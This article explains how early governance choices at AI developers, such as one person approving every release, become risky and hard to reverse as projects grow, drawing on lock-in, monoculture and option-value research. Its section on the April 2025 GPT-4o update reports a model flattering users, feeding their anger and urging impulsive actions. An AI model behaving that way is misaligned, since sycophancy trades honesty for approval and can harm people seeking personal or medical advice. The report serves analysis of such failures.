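# Long-term governance of AI projects: how growth in power changes the risk of early decisions

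## What does it mean for a decision to be harmless when small and dangerous when large?

Long-term governance of artificial intelligence (AI) projects concerns how these projects make decisions, and how well the arrangements they choose early on still work once they have grown. An AI project here means any organisation, or any programme within one, that develops advanced AI systems, whether it is a company, a nonprofit or a state body. Such a project has to decide some things almost immediately, including who owns it, who may sign contracts and who determines when a system is ready for the public. Founders can make these decisions quickly because little depends on them yet, but the decisions may remain in force after the conditions that justified them have changed.

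Suppose a project of ten people has trained a small language model, a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next, and a few hundred volunteers are trying it out. The ten agree that the chief executive alone approves each release. This rule is reasonable for them because they share a room, everybody knows who is responsible, and nobody waits a week for a committee. If the project releases a new version every week and the chief executive misjudges one in fifty, a bad version goes out about once a year. It invents facts or is rude to people, a volunteer complains, and an engineer restores the previous version the same afternoon.

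The same rule, applied by the same person with the same rate of error, becomes dangerous once the project's model can write working attack software, hundreds of millions of people use it, and thousands of firms have built products on it. A bad version still goes out about once a year, but many people can now misuse it in an afternoon, and restoring the old version breaks other firms' products. Nobody made a reckless decision along the way. The rule was never quite harmless, because one person's unchecked judgement was always going to fail now and then, but the failures used to do little damage.

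The constant error rate is an assumption. A real chief executive might get better with practice, or worse as the models become harder to judge, but the example's conclusion does not depend on her getting worse.

### Four kinds of scale

The release rule is a governance decision, meaning a choice about who may decide, under which rules, for whose benefit, and who can overrule them. The ten people specified only that the chief executive decides. They did not write down a test that a release must pass, state whose interests she should weigh, or give anyone the power to overrule her. In a small group these gaps hardly matter, because colleagues fill them by talking to each other.

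What grows around such a decision is its scale, which has four parts.

*Reach* is the number of people the project affects. A model that gives bad medical advice may mislead a few people when three hundred volunteers use it, and as many people as live in a city when it is part of a popular phone app.

*Capability* is what the systems can do. A chief executive who wrongly releases a model that writes clumsy poems embarrasses herself, but the same mistake could lead to many deaths if the model can give a novice expert help with a biological weapon.

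*Dependence* is how much others rely on the project. Switching a model off is the simplest remedy for a bad release, but once a hospital runs its appointments through the model, switching it off also does harm.

*Discretion* is how few people can stop the project. In the room of ten, perhaps two engineers know how to put a release live, and if either refuses, the release is delayed. With two thousand engineers, a manager can reassign the one who refuses. The chief executive's formal power hasn't changed, but an engineer's refusal no longer limits it informally.

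The division into four kinds of growth is for ease of explanation and isn't based on a theory. In a successful project the four usually rise together, but one can grow without the others. A secret state programme may have enormous capability and almost no reach, while a popular product may have enormous reach even though its model is mediocre. Growth in discretion is the easiest to overlook because it doesn't show up in sales figures or test scores.

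### What a frontier AI developer is, and who runs one

All this matters most for frontier AI developers, the organisations that train the most capable models of their day. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the California statute, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, a set of rules that link what their models can do to the safeguards they promise to have in place. The ten-person project, with its small model, falls outside both classes. The two thresholds roughly represent capability and market size, but neither measures discretion.

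Such a developer pays for its computing partly from sales and partly with outside funding. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest current case because it has just gone public and had to disclose its finances. A group of researchers who left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. In November 2026 it raised $81.3 billion in what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes as the largest initial public offering in history. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports from the company's filing that Anthropic has committed to buy or lease about $895 billion worth of goods and services, nearly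 all of it computing and infrastructure.

Suppliers have also invested. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft and Google among the firms that bought further shares privately, and Google also sells Anthropic computing. Anthropic may also borrow, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he hopes to use debt at some point. Each arrangement gives someone outside the project a stake in how soon the next model comes out. The ten people in the room had no such outsiders to consider when they wrote their release rule.

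In a company, the board of directors is the first body that could change the rule. Anthropic is incorporated in the US state of Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* says that the board manages a corporation's business or directs those who do. Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains, but the board can generally make business decisions without asking the stockholders first. A board could therefore take sole approval away from a chief executive in a single meeting, if its members want to and do not owe her their seats.

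A controlling share matters to that proviso. It is a holding with enough votes to decide whatever comes before the stockholders, usually including the election of directors, and it can be a small part of the company's value. Anthropic's seven co-founders own about a tenth of the company, but one special share gives them 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can decide how to cast that vote. A separate trust elects most of the board, so the founders' share does not settle everything. If the chief executive in the example held an ordinary controlling share, she could replace the directors who wanted a second signature on releases.

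A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors have a duty to balance competing interests. Justia's *2021 Delaware Code* (2021) lists these as the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its founding certificate. The board may therefore delay a profitable release for the sake of the people it would affect, and can point to the statute when investors complain. However, the duty doesn't specify how much weight those people's interests should get, and it doesn't change whatever arrangement the ten people left for approving releases.

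### Lock-in, technical debt and mission lock

A rule that has become dangerous is a smaller problem if people can still change it easily. Three terms describe what may make it hard to change.

Lock-in is the state in which nobody is both willing and able to do what reversing a choice would require. Early choices and accidents can lead there by making some later options easier and others harder, which social scientists call path dependence. The release rule has reached lock-in when investors have bought shares because of fast launches, department heads have built their schedules around one signature, and the only person with the authority to change the rule would lose by changing it.

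Technical debt is the future work that an engineering shortcut creates, and it often falls to people other than those who took the shortcut. One of the ten engineers writes release software that checks for one approver's name. Six years later, forty other programs rely on that check, its author has left, and anyone who wants to add a second approver must first find out what the change would break.

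A mission lock is a legal device meant to hold an organisation to its purpose when its owners or managers would prefer something else. One form is a body with no financial stake that appoints directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a trust of this sort that Anthropic added to its public benefit corporation. Founders create a mission lock deliberately, whereas lock-in mostly develops gradually, without their noticing.

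### The Collingridge dilemma

A release rule that will become dangerous is easiest to fix while the project is still ten people, but they may not yet know that it needs fixing. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem for technologies in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can steer it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify steering it in any particular direction. Technology Liberation Front (2018), a technology-policy blog, reproduces a shorter version of this point: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the harms are plain, control "has become costly and slow", a phrase that *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes from the book.

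Taken literally, the dilemma implies that nobody can ever control a technology well, which is false. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews several decades of cases. Nuclear power was Collingridge's leading example of an uncontrollable technology, but its accident record turned out far better than forecast in the 1970s. Civil aviation has grown steadily safer. The article attributes both results to controls built into equipment, training and routine, and to competent organisations running a limited number of sites or standardised machines. With air pollution, countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and cut their emissions afterwards. This worked, but the article counts it as a success only if nature does not collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime.

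That caveat matters for the release rule. Waiting is tolerable when harm builds up slowly and people can undo it, as they could in the room of ten, but it is a poor policy when a single mistaken release could do lasting damage. The same article lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage, and that description fits general-purpose AI well.

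The dilemma is also arguably less severe for governance decisions than for technologies. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* claims that it is no dilemma at all. That seems too strong, but Genus and Stirling draw the more modest point from Collingridge's work that people who lack knowledge of one technology may still know a good deal about similar past decisions. The ten people cannot know what their models will be able to do in six years, but they can learn from banks and armies what tends to happen when one person approves things and nobody is allowed to object. They still don't know whether their project will ever grow, or which check would suit it if it does.

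Two opposite errors follow. The first is binding the project too late. The project keeps its simple rule because nothing has gone wrong. By the time something does, the chief executive has the votes, customers depend on the product, and requiring a second signature means negotiating with a dozen parties. Even early evidence of danger may not prevent this error, because it is rarely conclusive. The UCLA article recounts an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that when the safe catch in a fishery is uncertain, political pressure leads to larger catches. A chief executive with a launch date and an ambiguous test result faces similar pressure to go ahead.

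The second error is binding the project to a rule too early. Suppose the ten people require three signatures and an outside panel for every release, and write this into their charter so that no successor can weaken it. Releases go from weekly to monthly, so the project learns more slowly what its models get wrong, which it needs to know to write a better rule. The panel's members, chosen for their skill at spotting offensive text, may be unable to help when the danger turns out to be attack software. A less careful rival may overtake the project, and then its rule would matter little. The founders may also be wrong about what the public needs, and the charter would make that mistake hard to correct.

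Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct. He called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its *control cost*, and where that cost is unknown he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes less. For the ten people this might mean a plain rule that lapses on a set date unless they renew it. But a rule that honest successors can easily correct is also easy for careless or greedy ones to discard. A mission lock works by raising the control cost, and whether that is wise depends on whether the founders distrust their successors more than themselves.

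California's legislators had to choose between the same two errors when they wrote their AI law. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, they passed a replacement that a California State Assembly analysis describes as much narrower, with a light touch that relies on transparency. The new law puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers and is expressly meant to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The legislators also required a yearly review of who counts as a frontier developer, and they acknowledged in the law's opening findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that the state may then need another law.

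## How does growth multiply the harm of a single choice?

The release rule in the ten-person project became dangerous even though the chief executive made mistakes no more often than before. The simplest account of why is a multiplication:

expected harm = exposures × chance of failure × severity × chance that nobody catches the failure in time

An exposure is an occasion when something could go wrong, such as one conversation with a chatbot. Severity is the damage one failure does. Expected harm is the average over many repetitions, so it can be small even when a disaster is possible.

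Suppose the chief executive approves a version that gives dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 10 million conversations, and each user has ten conversations a week. A thousand users have 10,000 conversations a week, so the failure happens about once every nineteen years. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users. On the same assumptions, the same failure would happen about 1,200 times a week in a product of that size, or once every eight minutes.

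The other factors can offset this growth, but not easily. If monitoring software catches nine in ten failures before anyone acts on the advice, it still misses 120 a week. The number of users has grown 1.2 million-fold, so the project would have to reduce the product of the other three factors 1.2 million-fold to keep the weekly harm at its original level.

Each user's risk has stayed the same and the benefits have grown with the number of users, so if the product was worth its risk for a thousand people, it may well be worth it for a billion. But the case for fixing the fault becomes far stronger, so leaving it alone goes from a sensible choice to a terrible one. Suppose a fix costs $1 million. For the first thousand users, that is $1,000 each to prevent one failure every nineteen years. For 1.2 billion users, it is less than a tenth of a cent each to prevent 1,200 failures a week.

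### Why a pilot can miss a failure that later becomes near certain

If each conversation fails with probability p, independently of the others, then it goes well with probability 1 − p, and n conversations all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a failure in 1 of 10 million conversations, this gives:

| Users | Conversations a week | Expected failures a week | Chance of at least one in a week |
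|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1.2 billion | 12 billion | 1,200 | practically 100% |

A ten-week pilot with 1,000 users would have about a 1% chance of showing the failure. Even a pilot without failures proves little. By the same formula, if 100,000 conversations pass without a failure, the project can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. At 12 billion conversations a week, a rate just under that limit would mean about 360,000 failures a week.

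Real conversations don't all carry the same risk. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) put the same queries to models many times and measured how often each query produced a harmful answer, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Some queries that the models usually refused still produced a harmful answer occasionally. As the researchers drew more queries, the success rate of the query most likely to produce one rose predictably. The average risk per query stays the same as more queries are drawn, but it goes up if someone recognises the most effective query and posts it online, since other people can then use it on purpose.

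### When everyone relies on the same model

Suppose 100 banks screen loan applications with software that wrongly rejects 1% of sound applicants, and each applicant tries all 100. Sound applicants average one wrong rejection each, whether the banks' errors are independent or all the banks use the same model. But if the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more banks wrongly reject the same person is below one in ten million. If the banks share a model, 99 sound applicants in 100 get every offer, while the remaining one is rejected everywhere and can't get around the mistake by going to another bank.

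The reliance of many decision-makers on one algorithm is usually called algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can also make decisions worse on average. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire takes the next name on the list, so it relies on a ranking with the same errors that influenced the first firm's choice. Its own evaluator would have given it an independent assessment of the remaining candidates.

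Their theorem has two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first candidate must be better on average than its second, and the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is an algorithm more accurate than humans that each firm does best to adopt, whatever the other does, even though the two would hire better people if neither used it. This paradox disappears when the algorithm is nearly perfect, because both firms can then hire well from its ranking.

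Most real cases lie between independent errors and identical ones. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for these cases. If N agents each have errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ². Adding agents shrinks only the first term. In a test of seven language models on 64 trading scenarios, the part that pooling could not remove was about half of a single model's variance. The test measured only behaviour that the gap between an asset's price and its true value did not explain, which may include some good judgement as well as error.

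Buying from different companies may protect customers less than it seems. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each chose a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About a fifth of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of that fifth were presumably poor candidates any sensible firm would reject.

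Models may also fail together because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the question-and-answer data allowing for difficulty, and much of the excess agreement vanished or even turned slightly negative. They could not tell whether the models really were close to independent or whether a group of similar models had made certain questions look hard. The difference doesn't matter to the bank's rejected applicant, because the 100 banks fail together either way. It does matter for the remedy, because a bank can escape one model's flaw by changing supplier, but that won't help with a case that defeats every model.

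Shared errors also do little damage if people ignore them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, partly because each error is a forecast minus the same outcome. Spiro then looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to people forecasting on Metaculus, a prediction website, and found none. The test was too weak to rule out a small effect, and skilled forecasters are probably less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

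Raghavan himself has since argued, in Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), that critics overstate the harm of monoculture. The paper points out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm, and that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and remove. It accepts that varied algorithms gather more information than one equally good algorithm, unless someone can combine the varied ones. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a theoretical paper, likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its hiring model. These are good arguments about hiring, but the first depends on the fixed number of jobs, which means that when one applicant is wrongly rejected, another gets the job. It doesn't apply if a shared model gives a hundred hospitals the same wrong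 dose, because no other patient gains from the error.

### Where harm grows faster than use

The multiplication treats severity and the chance of failure as fixed while the number of users grows. In practice both can rise.

Severity can jump when a model becomes capable enough for a bad answer to work. Suppose a piece of attack software takes twenty correct steps, and a mistake in any one of them makes it useless. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time produces working software about 1% of the time. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, the whole works about 82% of the time. The model has improved by less than a quarter on each step, but a failure to refuse the request is now about seventy times as dangerous. The ten people might not notice, because a test that only counts refusals would give the same result as before. (The calculation assumes that the steps are independent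 and that the user can't repair mistakes. A skilled user could do more with the weaker model, which would make the jump smaller.)

Growth can raise the chance of failure because some people try to cause failures, and more users give them more to gain. Suppose that finding a trick to make a chatbot leak private data costs $50,000, and each victim's data sells for $1. With 1,000 users the trick isn't worth finding, but with 100 million it could bring in 2,000 times what it cost. This argument is about incentives, so it can't be used to estimate how fast attacks increase with size. If products share a weakness, an attacker may be able to target more users than any one project has. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that products could share weaknesses because developers routinely train open models on the outputs of a few leading ones, and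 may copy exploitable flaws along with the skills.

A second experiment by Ross and colleagues suggests what a shared weakness can do. They simulated a market in which AI traders and random traders bought and sold an asset. With accurate information, the price followed the asset's true value more closely as the share of AI traders rose. The researchers then gave every trader false commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI models, the commentary misled them all in the same direction, and the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. The simulation covered a single asset with a few runs per condition, and the researchers leave open whether the result holds outside finance.

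### The sycophancy update of April 2025

A choice can also pass a small test and then fail in wide use even when the failure is not rare. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

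OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and other changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

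Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk for a while, but no launch test measured it. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague unease and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

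A larger trial of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the users presumably got the flattery too and they approved of it. More users would mostly have meant more approval. The formula for the chance of at least one failure is useful only for failures that somebody recognises.

OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the update could have reached at most roughly that many. OpenAI did not report how many people received sycophantic answers or came to harm. By Sunday 27 April, the company knew that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, its staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This reduced much of the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

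OpenAI also noticed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. Flattery about a plan to stop taking medication may do far more harm than flattery about a poem, so this change in use made the same fault more serious without any decision by OpenAI. The company concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch, and promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. This is OpenAI's own account, and it leaves out who made the release decision and whether the testers could have appealed against it.

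### Does size also make a project safer?

A large project has more money for safety, can test more, and has more users to report faults. If these advantages reduce the failure rate faster than use grows, total harm falls.

For ordinary mistakes, error rates may be falling fast enough to offset the growth in use. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reports OpenAI's finding that one of its newer models gave about 68% fewer answers with factual errors than an earlier one on difficult financial, medical and legal queries. A table in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, shows weekly users growing 2.4 times between March 2025 and autumn 2026. A 68% fall in the error rate would more than offset that growth, but offsetting the twelvefold growth since November 2023 would take a fall of about 92%. Earlier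 models may also have reduced errors over that longer period. These are internal tests of factual errors, and rarer, worse failures may not have declined at the same rate.

Money should help with those as well. OpenAI takes in about $10 billion a quarter, according to Mediasat, so a $10 million testing programme would use a thousandth of one quarter's revenue. A developer can also learn more from each test. Jones and colleagues extrapolated the trend in the highest-risk queries from a small sample to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is impressive for a method that needs so few queries, but it works only if the test queries resemble what people will ask, and 90,000 is tiny beside 12 billion conversations a week.

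Other models will do much of the extra testing, so shared errors are a problem again. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, partly because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several models could cover for each other's programming mistakes. Taking the majority result of five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that independent errors would have allowed. Checking with five models is better than checking with one, but a project that treats the five checks as independent will overestimate its safety.

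The sycophancy episode shows the advantage of faster detection more clearly. OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of completing the release, whereas a project with 300 volunteers might have needed months to distinguish a change in tone from a few odd conversations. In the medical example, a product with 1.2 billion users would have its first failure within minutes. If the developer recognised it at once and restored the old version within a day, about 170 failures would occur, instead of 1,200 a week for years.

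OpenAI could end its mistake in about a day because the previous GPT-4o still existed and the company could restore it itself. Correcting a mistake in a contract or a shareholder's voting rights would have required other people's consent. Even during that day, the harm would grow in proportion to the number of users, and restoring an old version does not retrieve attack software that somebody has already copied.

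## Why do early choices become hard to reverse?

The ten people could easily have replaced their release rule in its first week, but six years later many others depend on it and may object to a change. The economist W. Brian Arthur built the best-known model of how an early choice gains this kind of support, in "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events" (1989).

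### Arthur's model

Arthur imagined two technologies, A and B, competing for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each user chooses once and takes whichever technology is worth more to her at that moment. Both technologies have increasing returns, meaning each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for instance because more repair shops open.

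To a user who prefers A, A is worth a + r·n_A and B is worth b + r·n_B. Here a and b are what the technologies would be worth to her if nobody else used them (a is larger), n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, and r is the value that each earlier adopter adds. She chooses B, in spite of her own preference, when

b + r·n_B > a + r·n_A, which is the same as n_B − n_A > (a − b)/r.

If a = 10, b = 8 and r = 0.1, the right-hand side is 20. Once B is more than 20 adopters ahead, even people who prefer A choose B. People who prefer B already choose it, so every new user then adds to B's lead. If the preferences of B's supporters are the mirror image, A wins in the same way once it is more than 20 ahead.

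Until then the lead moves up and down at random, like a running count of heads minus tails. It will eventually reach 21 in one direction or the other, after 441 adopters on average. Nobody can know at the start which technology will win, but once B is ten ahead, its chance of winning is 74%. Without increasing returns (r = 0), each technology would keep about half the users, and the order in which people arrived would make no lasting difference.

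In the model, waiting also makes a reversal more expensive. Suppose a sponsor pays people who prefer A to choose it. When B's lead is 100, the first person needs a payment of 8, the next needs 7.9, and so on, so bringing the lead back to 20 costs 324. From a lead of 1,000, it costs about 48,000. A lead ten times as large is therefore roughly 150 times as expensive to undo, even if nobody who prefers B arrives in the meantime.

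In another of Arthur's examples, everyone has the same preferences and the worse technology still wins. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten. The first user sensibly chooses A, and so does everyone after her. After a hundred adoptions A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34. The ten people could make the same kind of mistake with their release rule, since one person's approval works best at the beginning, when they most need speed.

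### From adopters to people who rely on a rule

People can come to depend on a governance rule, even though it has no adopters in Arthur's sense. Besides investors, they may include engineers who joined because they wouldn't have to wait for committees, and customers whose products need frequent updates. Suppose that requiring a second signature on each release would prevent $2 million of harm a year, but the delay would cost each firm that relies on the product $100,000 a year. The second signature would be worth its cost with fewer than 20 such firms, but with more than 20, the firms would lose more than it saves.

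That calculation holds the harm from a bad release constant, as Arthur held a and b constant, but the harm grows with the number of users. The second signature may therefore still be worth having, even with a thousand dependent firms. But the firms are certain to lose from it and will complain to the project, while most of the people it would protect don't know they are at risk. A rule can therefore become locked in even when changing it would benefit society as a whole.

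The comparison is imperfect in other ways too. The users in Arthur's model decide separately, whereas a board can change a rule for everyone with a single vote. This should make governance easier to reverse than a technical standard. Arthur's users have equal influence, but an investor with a veto may matter more than a million customers who don't know the rule exists. His users also never leave, whereas a project's staff resign and its contracts expire.

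The model also leaves out any feedback that weakens the leader. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises recent accounts of gradual AI catastrophe for the same omission, arguing that people notice what is happening to them and organise against it. A release rule that causes a public disaster will gain opponents as well as people who depend on it. Arthur's formula can explain why a rule becomes hard to change, but the ten people can't use it to calculate how many months they have left to change theirs.

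### Do people really get stuck with bad choices?

The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. In "Clio and the Economics of QWERTY" (1985), the economic historian Paul David traced its layout to the 1870s, when typewriter makers had to stop the metal arms that carried the letters from jamming. Typists learned QWERTY because employers had QWERTY machines, which employers kept buying because typists knew the layout. Later machines no longer jammed in the same way, but hardly anybody switched when August Dvorak patented a supposedly faster layout in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

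Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990). They found that the Navy's experiments were badly designed and that Dvorak himself may have been involved in them. They preferred a 1956 study for the US government, in which typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard did no better than QWERTY typists who received extra practice.

In their 1995 paper, "Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History", Liebowitz and Margolis made a more general objection. An early choice may last without being any worse than the alternatives. It may also turn out worse than an option that nobody could have known was better at the time, which is bad luck rather than evidence of a bad decision. The worrying case is one where people knew of a better option and could have had it, but still got stuck with a worse one. Liebowitz and Margolis thought such cases were rare, because whoever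 fixes the problem can usually make money from it. For example, the maker of a better keyboard could rent it out cheaply, pay for the training, and share in the gains.

They were probably right about keyboards, or at least the evidence that QWERTY is much worse is weak. But their general objection depends on somebody being able to collect the gain from a correction. An employer whose typists get faster keeps the extra output. If a second signature prevents an attack on a hospital in another country, neither the project nor the hospital knows that it did, so the project can't charge anybody for the benefit. An insurer or a regulator could create some of the missing incentive by charging careless developers more.

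The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in "Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics" (2000) that political institutions are more likely than markets to get stuck with early choices. A firm with a bad product loses sales, but voters find it hard to tell which institution caused which result. Politicians rarely stay in office long enough to benefit from slow reforms. People who gain power under a set of rules can use it to protect those rules. The designers of institutions also often deliberately make them hard to change because they don't trust their successors.

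Customers will leave an AI company if its product is poor, but they have little reason to leave just because nobody can overrule its chief executive. Competition may even favour a riskier governance rule if it speeds up launches. In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) applies work on path dependence by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to AI. The paper suggests that early decisions about regulation and corporate deployment may have lasting effects on who benefits and who bears the risks. Harré infers this from how other institutions have developed and does not test it on AI projects.

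### What happened when young firms changed their founders' plans

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe observed in "Social Structure and Organizations" (1965) that organisations often keep features from the period when their type first appeared. Industries older than the factory, for example, still relied more on family labour and self-employment than newer industries did. Later researchers called this imprinting. Stinchcombe suggested that an old structure might survive because it still worked best, because people with an interest in it defended it, or because it faced no competition.

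Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave a different explanation in "Structural Inertia and Organizational Change" (1984). Customers and investors prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. Reliability depends on routines that staff repeat consistently, and those routines are hard to change, so the organisations that survive tend to be the rigid ones. Hannan and Freeman expected rigidity to increase with age and size. They also expected an attempt to change an organisation's core, such as its mission or lines of authority, to temporarily raise its risk of failing, because its people would have to relearn how to work together.

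Under one definition, an organisation is inert if it changes more slowly than the world around it. An AI developer could rewrite its release rule every year and still be inert in this sense if its models outgrew each version of the rule within a few months.

The closest thing to a test of that theory is the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton started in the mid-1990s. With colleagues, they followed nearly 200 young technology firms in Silicon Valley. Interviewers asked founders how they had originally thought about organising the firm, and current chief executives how they thought about it now. The researchers sorted the answers by what was supposed to keep employees at the firm (money, interesting work or a sense of belonging), how the firm chose people, and how it controlled their work. A few combinations turned up repeatedly. For instance,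 founders of "commitment" firms hired people who would fit in and relied on loyalty and shared values to guide them, while founders of "bureaucracy" firms relied on formal procedures.

Founders' ideas continued to shape their firms long after the early days. In "Building the Iron Cage" (1999), Baron, Hannan and Burton found that firms with bureaucratic founders went on to employ more managers and administrators for their size than firms whose founders had favoured commitment. In "Labor Pains" (2001), they reported that firms that changed their founders' model lost more staff than firms that kept it, especially their longest-serving employees, and that firms with higher turnover then grew more slowly. In a 2002 overview, Baron and Hannan reported that firms that changed their model were also more likely to fail.

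Changing the model may not have caused all of this. A firm already in trouble has more reason to reorganise, and although the researchers adjusted for many differences between firms, they couldn't assign changes at random. The founders also recalled their intentions years later, and those intentions concerned employment more than the power to overrule a chief executive. Requiring a second signature on releases is a smaller change than replacing loyalty with procedures. The result about long-serving staff is still a warning for an AI project, because those staff are the most likely to remember why a rule exists and what happened before it.

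### The value of being able to stop

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) and, separately, Claude Henry (1974) worked out the value of this preference. Both papers cover decisions such as whether to build on wild land, which the builder can't restore if it later turns out to be valuable.

Suppose the project can sign a long contract that promises a partner frequent releases. The contract pays 10 now. Later, it pays another 10 with probability 0.7, but with probability 0.3 the models become dangerous and keeping the promise costs 30. A shorter contract pays 2 less now but lets the project stop the releases if the models become dangerous.

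| | Now | Later, good case (0.7) | Later, bad case (0.3) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long contract | 10 | 10 | −30 | 8 |
| Contract the project can stop | 8 | 10 | 0 | 15 |

The long contract's expected total is 10 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = 8, and the other contract's is 8 + 0.7 × 10 = 15. Stopping avoids an expected loss of 9, so the project should be willing to give up as much as 9 now for the right to stop. Here it gives up only 2.

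A founder can easily miss this. If she compares the long contract only with doing nothing, she will sign it, because its value is positive. If she replaces the uncertain future with its average, a loss of 2, and forgets that she could stop, she will value the shorter contract at 8 − 2 = 6 and reject it. Henry showed that this averaging makes people choose the irreversible option too often. The result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, because the table only adds up expected values.

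The shorter contract's advantage depends on the project learning about the danger in time and acting on it. If the project recognises the bad case with probability q, the shorter contract is worth 6 + 9q, which beats the long contract when q is above 22%. That is a low threshold for a careful project with a good monitoring team. But the UCLA article's fisheries example, where uncertainty led to larger catches, suggests that people who have the right to stop may not use it.

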